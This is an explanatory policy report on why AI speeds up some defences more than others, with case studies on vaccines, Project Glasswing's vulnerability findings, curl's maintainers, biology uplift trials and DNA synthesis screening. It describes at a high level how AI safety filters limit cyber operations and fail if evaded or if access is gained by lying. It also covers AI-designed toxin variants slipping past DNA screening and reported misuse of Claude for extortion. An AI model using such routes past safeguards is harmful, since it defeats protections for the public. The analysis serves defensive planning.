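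Stockpiled respirators also have to reach people who can wear them properly. American employers who issue reusable respirators must usually run a full protection programme, which can include a medical evaluation for each worker. The Federation of American Scientists wants regulators to publish in advance the conditions under which they would relax these rules. It also wants employers to keep the respirators at the workplace, which for many small firms would take only a box in a closet.

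### Cleaner indoor air

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria in the air but mostly doesn't penetrate the outer layer of dead skin, so people could in principle stay in a room while the lamps are on. Older germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength that can burn skin and eyes, so installers have to point them away from people.

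Laboratory tests can show fairly quickly how well a lamp kills microbes. It takes longer to learn what years of exposure do to people's eyes and skin, or how much the lamps' ozone matters in a badly ventilated room. AI can help analyse the results, but a researcher who wants five years of exposure data has to wait five years or settle for indirect evidence. The committees that write exposure limits and building standards also need this safety evidence.

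Installation may take even longer than the research. Suppose a country wants far-UVC lamps in a million rooms and each crew of electricians can fit ten rooms a day. A thousand crews would need 100 working days, and a hundred crews would need about four years. Software that planned every lamp's position instantly wouldn't change either figure. IFP expects some defences, including far-UVC, to be adopted too slowly for the worst pandemics.

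Portable air cleaners need only a socket, so a school can use them the day they arrive. They are a better choice for a deadline a few months away, if the school buys them before demand surges. Better filters in existing ventilation systems fall in between, because some buildings can take them immediately and others need stronger fans.

### Vaccines and drugs

Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The company settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence of the virus, but the remaining work took more than eleven months.

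| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From finished design to first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| From first volunteer to start of the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| From start of the large trial to US authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only the few days before 13 January. But the quick design depended on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and mRNA, and AI can shorten such research. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold does. Faster research like this could help scientists prepare vaccines for other virus families before an outbreak.

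Trials are harder to shorten. Moderna gave two doses 28 days apart, and American regulators wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for the typical participant. Those waits add up to about 88 days. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19 naturally so they could compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Moderna's dosing schedule and the same safety rule would take up all but 12 of those days. The goal is realistic only if scientists have tested a similar vaccine before the threat is recognised, or if regulators accept less evidence at first and collect the rest during the rollout.

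Operation Warp Speed did the physical work first, paying companies to expand factories and make doses while vaccine trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown its doses away, but when a trial succeeded, the first deliveries could go out almost immediately. Factories that can switch between vaccines reduce the potential waste, because workers can equip them before anyone knows which virus is coming.

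Current spending leaves much of this work undone. ASPR planned to spend $10 million in 2026 on countermeasures for "Disease X", a name for a disease nobody has identified yet. That is about 1 per cent of the $1.05 billion budget of BARDA, the American agency that develops medical countermeasures.

### Control equipment that nobody can patch in place

Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants use small industrial computers to open valves, run pumps and trip circuit breakers. Many of these computers stay in service for more than ten years. Some are so old that their makers no longer issue patches, and others can't be patched while the plant is running. If one of them has a flaw, the owner may have to replace it.

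AI can make the early steps of these defences much faster without completing the defences much sooner. Suppose a water company needs three months to find its vulnerable controllers, three to choose and test replacements, and six for delivery, and can install them only during a shutdown that happens every two years. If the last shutdown has just ended, the new controllers will be ready after 12 months but can't be installed until month 24. If AI cut the first two steps to a few days, the controllers would be ready after about six months, but the installation date wouldn't change.

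The speed-up helps if it gets the equipment ready for an earlier shutdown. If the next shutdown had been due in month 9, the faster company would have been ready for it, while the slower one would have had to wait another two years. Managers can get the same advantage by listing old equipment and agreeing on replacements now. The company can also pay for an extra shutdown, though customers may lose water for a while.

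Military equipment can take longer still to change. According to Generous and colleagues, even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They argue that defence planners have relied on their own programmes keeping pace with the science available to their opponents, and that AI will speed up that science much more than the programmes. A water company is less constrained than a weapons laboratory, but it also can't experiment freely on equipment that has to keep working.

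While owners wait, they can disconnect the most vulnerable machines or put a newer device in front of them to filter commands. AI can help find where those measures are needed, but someone at the plant still has to check that the measures won't block a command needed in an emergency.

### Could robots and new rules shorten the physical steps?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that factors other than intelligence would limit what very capable AI could do, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots. These factors include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

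He still expects rapid progress. He guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of advances in biology within 5 to 10 years, mainly by making important discoveries more often. He is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must often finish one before they can plan the next. Running many experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other's results.

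A more optimistic view is that physical steps could take less time than they do today. Robots could run laboratories and factories day and night, better tests on cells could replace some animal experiments, and regulators could drop requirements that add little safety. Amodei accepts much of this and expects AI to help people get around many bottlenecks over time. He thinks regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. He also points out that trials are often slow because most drugs have small effects, which take thousands of patients to detect. A drug with a large effect would need a smaller trial.

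Respirator approval times support the optimists on regulation. Using 2020 technology, NIOSH expected to approve respirators in two weeks instead of the usual three months or so. For vaccines, two months is shorter than the 88 days of waiting built into Moderna's trial, so regulators would have had to change their requirements as well as work faster.

Robots help less when the deadline is close, because someone has to build and install them first. By the earlier calculation, robots and reforms would have to double the speed of a 12-month physical job roughly every eight months for waiting to get the job done sooner. Programming with AI may well be improving that fast. There is no record of mask factories or vaccine trials speeding up at nearly that rate, so even someone who expects robots to transform manufacturing within a decade has good reason to order a filter machine today.

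### What has to start before the threat is confirmed

A new respiratory virus can spread around the world in weeks, so any defence that takes longer than that to prepare has to be ready beforehand. For respirators, this means buying them in advance. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that existing stockpiles and the world's factories together would probably not protect workers in vital industries if someone engineered a highly transmissible pathogen. Preparing indoor air defences means starting the long exposure studies and fitting equipment in hospitals and other crowded buildings before an outbreak.

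Nobody can make the exact vaccine for a new virus before it appears, but governments can test prototypes for the most worrying virus families, sign agreements with trial sites and keep some factory capacity ready. Owners of old control equipment should order replacements in time for the next shutdown, starting with the machines whose failure would do the most harm. Final dose planning, software and most of the paperwork can wait, since AI is likely to speed them up.

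If the threat never comes, the losses vary a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of reusable respirators at around $3 per worker per year, or about $150 million a year for 50 million workers. It cites estimates, based on the historical record, that the chance of another pandemic within 20 years is between 4 per cent and somewhat more than 11 per cent. Two generations of respirators could easily expire without a pandemic, although workers could use them during wildfires or bad flu seasons. AI-assisted attacks would raise the odds of a pandemic by an amount that can't be estimated from the historical record.

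Money spent on cleaner air isn't wasted if no pandemic arrives, because cleaner air would still prevent some colds and flu every winter. A water company that replaces a 20-year controller five years early loses about a quarter of the controller's useful life. Idle vaccine factories are the hardest to justify, because they need trained staff and maintenance every year and may produce nothing. Buying late can also cost a lot. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) counted 43 emergency contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, that agencies arranged for COVID-19 medical supplies after the shortages had begun.

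Manufacturers have borne some of the losses from past false alarms. Dan Reese, whose company is the largest American maker of medical N95s, spent his savings on expanding during the H1N1 outbreak of 2009 and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. In 2020 he and other manufacturers told the Associated Press that they were reluctant or unable to pay for new fabric machines, and the official in charge of the government's supply task force wouldn't guarantee purchases for 2021. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading stockpile purchases over the shelf life of the equipment, so that factories have steady orders between emergencies. If a government wants new fabric machines running before the next threat, it will probably have to place those orders before it knows whether the threat is real.

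## Did cyber defenders get ahead of AI-enabled attackers?

Cyber defence depends less on factories and clinical trials than biological defence does, so AI should speed it up sooner. The first full test came in 2025 and 2026. Defenders with early access to the best models found far more software flaws than before, and some companies quickly fixed their own products. But volunteer-run projects fixed only a small share of the flaws AI found, and nobody has good figures on how many computers have the fixes installed.

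### From a flaw to an installed fix

Closing a software flaw takes five steps. Someone has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described how security reports were handled at curl, a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers. Seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. They usually replied within an hour, then spent hours to several days assessing the claim. Most reports didn't describe a security problem. For the few that did, the team agreed on a severity with the sender and worked out a patch.

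AI has shortened the first of these steps most, but it has also helped with checking. *Anthropic Puts Claude 4.5 on Cyber Defense Frontlines* (Ticong, 2025) reports that HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for others, said an Anthropic model had cut its average intake time by 44 per cent. AI can also draft patches, but a maintainer must still check that each one fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. AI has helped least with installation, which still depends on when hospitals can take machines offline.

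Speeding up only the first step can slow the later ones. If AI produces more reports than maintainers can handle, a typical flaw may wait longer for a fix than before.

### Early signs

Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used language models to build systems that searched millions of lines of code for flaws to patch (The Decoder, *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*). In the final, by DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had already found a real flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release, which is the ideal result for defenders because users had nothing to install.

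By early 2026, AI was finding serious flaws in well-tested products. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

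Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to use the time until then. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

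The company published its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, but completing whole attacks suggests that AI had shortened the attacker's work as well as the defender's.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its AI security program, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company warned that similar models could be widely available, including to criminals, within six to twelve months (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*).

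### Companies that fix their own code

Glasswing's partners mostly searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. People often mix up the two sets of results.

The partners' results look good. By late May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (hereafter "serious" flaws). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. According to Elektroniktidningen's Swedish report *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

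Mozilla could move quickly because its own staff confirm the flaw, write the fix and send out the update, which most copies of Firefox install automatically. Other companies have also fixed their own code quickly with commercially available models. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

In October Anthropic published a much larger figure. CNA reported that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws had so far been rated serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey, and only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), which makes an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic thinks the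 true number is at least five times higher, but that is hard to check because the organisations that answered may not be typical.

Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches so far, about 7 per cent of the number of flaws. That percentage is only a rough measure of progress, since one patch can fix several flaws and companies may sensibly leave minor ones for later. Still, it suggests that even well-funded companies find flaws much faster than they fix them.

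Each patch also makes work for customers. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A hospital that used to test a handful of patches a month may now have to test dozens. While it tests them, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the supplier fixed.

### Projects that depend on volunteers

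The open-source results are less encouraging. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as severe as the model's rating.

By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before details become public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

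Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it understates how long patching takes, because 455 of the 530 flaws were still open and the slowest fixes would be among them.

We can check the first reason against later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

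| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from about 6 to 12 per cent. But Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day over this period, while maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

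The 90-day window no longer explains much of this, because it had passed by late August for every flaw that Anthropic reported before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 970 of the 1,596 would still have no known patch. Some of these may be duplicates, bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix, or flaws that they fixed quietly. The main explanation now seems to be that maintainers have too much to do.

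Possible flaws also sit in a queue before they are reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. Roughly 28,000 were still waiting.

### The critics' case

The best-known criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in showing customers which ones matter. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and calls the result "a staggering failure".

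The 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger cover less than 1 per cent of the 37,966 flaws, which is an unfair measure of how maintainers are doing because nobody has told them about most of those flaws. The number of fixes is also in dispute. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629, almost three times as many. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By November, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. VulnCheck's claim that fixes have almost stopped therefore depends on using the ledger. Anthropic could settle this by making its two records agree.

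VulnCheck also cites about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second record of one of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck seems to have misread the label. Delay does cause some waste, though. In September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

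His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real also needs care, because that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, both of which can waste maintainers' time.

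The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's word. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos was ahead at carrying out whole attacks, but it is less clear whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws.

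### What happened at curl

Curl provides some of the best evidence on this question because its maintainers publish their assessments of reported flaws. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws in curl. The maintainers judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a security flaw of low severity. Other AI tools had already helped the project remove 200 to 300 bugs, so there may have been fewer left to find. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* quotes Stenberg, curl's lead developer, as calling the focus on Mythos a distraction because many good models exist. People using those models had found 11 security flaws in half a release cycle, which equaled curl's record for a full cycle.

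This supports part of Schneier's view, but it is worrying for defenders. If widely available models can find many of the same flaws, attackers don't have to wait for a copy of Mythos.

By October curl's key maintainers all felt overloaded, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He announced that people should now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, which is a problem if someone has underestimated a flaw. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so the change should greatly reduce the team's private work.

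On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner to try to shorten its own queue. The free service sends AI findings directly to projects that sign up, with no human review. Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports.

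Maintainers' experiences have varied. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, an encryption library, told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit because an engineer can verify them immediately. A Russian report, *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), says only two of the 74 findings sent to the encryption library wolfSSL were false. It also cites Stenberg as saying the scanner had helped find one of curl's most serious flaws in years.

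On 5 November, curl received 45 reports in a single email. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the scanner rated 44 of them low severity and one medium, and also reported 23 ordinary bugs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives early results for 34 of the 45. Nineteen weren't security flaws and six were low-severity flaws. By VulnCheck's count, the other nine were still awaiting a decision.

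Curl rejected about three quarters of the reports it had judged, while the professional testers rejected one in 97. The testers looked only at serious findings, which probably explains much of the difference. A project could ask Anthropic to send only serious findings and leave the rest until it has time for them.

### Giving defenders better access

Glasswing is an example of *differential access*, which means giving defenders more capable or less restricted AI than the public gets. It is meant to give defenders the lead they would otherwise have only by luck. Anthropic had good reason to restrict Mythos. In June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

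In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes restrictions for security professionals who pass its checks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Hospitals, maintainers and individual researchers with a good record can apply.
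- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each one with the US government.

Anthropic tested the restrictions by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. For a user outside the programme, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic thus relies mainly on the filters to keep this ability from the public, so the approach fails if someone gets round them or gains access by lying about who they are.

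Developers can also share a model's findings but not the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them direct access to it. This makes misuse harder, but customers can't ask the model for help with an unexpected attack.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme relaxes some restrictions for users who verify their identity, and its Daybreak programme gives vetted professionals access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which The Next Web said in May was not available to the public. Defenders who haven't applied in advance may still get stuck during an emergency, as Hugging Face did in July. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days, but a Red Team review may take weeks, so hospitals and software suppliers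 should apply before they need help.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let people read a site's database without logging in.

VulnCheck thinks this figure undermines Anthropic's warnings, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that attackers had easier options. The figure covers only published flaws that Anthropic found. It leaves out any that criminals or spies found with their own AI and kept secret, which would show whether attackers are ahead. Attackers also don't always need a new flaw. By August 2025, Anthropic had reported that people were misusing Claude for extortion, fraud and espionage.

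A flaw that moves through every step without waiting can be fixed before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to patch a flaw and users take another three months to install the patch. The three months is a rough figure based on the rating agency Moody's, which found that exploited flaws typically take that long to patch, as Poireault's magazine reported in October. The whole process then takes about three and a half months, slightly less than the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing the frontier on cyber tasks.

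By early November 2026, maintainers had released known patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If defenders had four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, their deadline fell between August and November. Anthropic's own estimate of six to twelve months, made in June, would give them until at least December, but that would still leave maintainers little time to write the remaining fixes and users even less time to install them.

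Defenders therefore got ahead at finding flaws, and companies such as Mozilla that control their own updates probably got ahead at fixing them too. In much of the open-source software that everyone else relies on, defenders lost most of their lead before people could benefit from it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, so some of the 629 flaws may still be unpatched on hospital computers.

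More scanning won't help much until people can deal with the results. Most of Anthropic's support has come as model credits, including another $35 million in August. Credits can help maintainers draft and test patches, but they don't pay for maintainers' time or for hospital staff to work the night shift. Hospitals can protect themselves without waiting for each patch, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs so that staff notice a break-in early.

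## What must be in place before AI can help make biological weapons?

The most useful biological defences stop a person from making a dangerous pathogen, or are already in place when the first people fall ill. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes longer because they need physical protection or a vaccine. Meanwhile, people who feel well may already be spreading the disease. How soon countries need these defences depends on how much AI can help an attacker, and the evidence on that is mixed.

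### How near is the deadline?

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

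Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

The models may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, although chance could explain the difference. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

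Developers have been more cautious. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is rated "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a beginner create a known threat. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that the first model the company treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, while the trial was still running. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

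The trial and the developers' judgements can both be right. Mythos 5 came out about a year after most of the models in the trial. The judgements and the trial also concern people with different levels of expertise, and beginners often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question as an expert can. In one of the trial's tasks, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it. Written tests of biological knowledge don't measure skill at handling cells.

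Developers and researchers also use different standards of proof. A company may treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, whereas researchers running a trial report an effect only if the data are strong enough to show one. Hong and colleagues' data are compatible with both no effect and an effect large enough to worry a cautious company.

Trials like this are probably too slow to be the only signal planners act on. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the results came out six months later. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so by then anyone may have been able to download models as good as those in the trial. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be useful, but defenders can't wait for the result. Defenses against well-resourced groups need to be ready by the day those groups can get a model like Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

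### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most disease surveillance looks for particular pathogens. A PCR test, for example, copies a stretch of genetic material that the laboratory chose in advance. This is quick and sensitive, but it can't find a pathogen that nobody expected. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or a batch of nasal swabs. Software then compares the fragments with known organisms and flags suspicious ones, which might include pieces of a new or engineered virus.

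Searching this broadly is expensive. Most of the genetic material in wastewater comes from bacteria, human cells and other background sources, so a laboratory has to read many fragments to find a few from one virus. The price of reading a billion pairs of fragments has fallen below $1,000, an eighth of what specialists had estimated two years earlier. But according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), the method still costs more than targeted testing and typically takes at least several days. The method also requires people to collect and prepare the samples and keep the laboratory running.

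Better sensitivity can gain useful time. Suppose infections double every five days. A network that detects an outbreak when 0.1 per cent of people are infected, instead of 1 per cent, gains about 17 days, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If the virus's share of the genetic material rises in line with infections, the earlier detection requires about ten times as much sequencing. Another tenfold increase in sequencing would gain another 17 days.

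Some of this gain is lost while the laboratory processes the sample. In March 2026, SecureBio, an American nonprofit that runs metagenomic surveillance, reported that its best time from collecting a wastewater sample to warning local health officials about measles was seven days. It sees a way to cut this to five days and, with heavy investment, eventually to three. The table shows what share of the population would be infected by the time officials were warned.

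| Infected when the sample is taken | Results in 7 days | In 5 days | In 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

If results took seven days and nothing slowed the outbreak, the more sensitive network would alert officials about 26 days before a tenth of the population was infected, and the less sensitive network about 10 days before.

### Who is watching, and who pays

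In the United States, the surveillance networks with broad coverage are mostly not the ones that can find unknown pathogens. Between 2020 and 2025, the CDC, the national public health agency, spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance. According to Adalja and colleagues, this supported testing at airports and around 1,500 sampling sites covering about 45 per cent of the population. But most American programmes use PCR to look for known diseases such as measles and influenza.

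The main metagenomic network, CASPER, is much smaller. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes it as a coalition of research groups, and it covered twenty cities in October 2025. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times, including a single case in an area with more than a million people. SecureBio points out that nobody knows how many cases the network missed. SecureBio also runs a programme in Boston that had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs by March 2026. Swabs contain less irrelevant material than wastewater but cover far fewer people.

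CDC's funding for wastewater testing fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 would cut it to $70 million. If the number of sites fell in proportion, $70 million would support about 290 of the original 1,500. CDC could limit the loss of coverage by keeping sites in the largest cities, but trained staff may leave, and replacing them would take time. Much of the money was emergency funding for COVID-19. Congress had not replaced it with a dedicated budget for wastewater testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

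CDC's 2027 budget request includes Biothreat Radar, a programme that would use metagenomic testing at ports of entry. IFP has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system. CASPER depends partly on private donors. SecureBio's detection team listed Open Philanthropy as its main funder under its earlier name, Nucleic Acid Observatory. The UK Health Security Agency has a government-funded project to develop wastewater tests for pandemic threats.

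More sequencing won't help if nobody acts on the results. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a system that finds an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the wastewater of three large cities. The virus's genetic sequence differs by 15 per cent from that of known influenza, and an AI tool flags it as a possible new threat. Someone then has to decide whether the finding reflects contamination, harmless background material or the start of a pandemic, and whether to warn the public.

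If officials take five days to agree on who has that authority, they lose as much time as doubling the amount of sequencing would save. They could settle this now at little cost. They could also fix some simpler problems, such as airport programmes that don't routinely send their findings to the nearest city.

### Checking orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent an outbreak, whereas detection starts to work only after somebody is infected. A researcher who wants a particular gene can send its sequence to a company that makes DNA to order. Before shipping the DNA, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowledge on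 a computer and a biological capability. The check works whichever AI model the customer used, including one with no safeguards.

However, AI can make the sequence check less reliable. A design tool may produce a protein that does the same thing as a known toxin but has a different sequence. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's makers on a patch, after which the tools caught most of the designs. The researchers studied the designs only on computers, so some that got through might not have worked. Suppliers can install a patch like this quickly, but it doesn't help with orders that nobody screens.

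Nucleic acid screening is still the main gap. The first American screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government later made screening a condition of federal research funding, then reversed the requirement in mid-2025. The White House issued a replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027.

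According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new US policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of genetic code), verify their customers and report orders they can't resolve. NIST will test the screening software. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA, which must generally run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

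The policy doesn't cover private companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money. A supplier that serves only those customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier, pass it early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, and require binding rules within a year. Even if Congress does so, the rules might not arrive until 2028.

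The rules are also incomplete elsewhere. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and member states had to approve it before it could become law.

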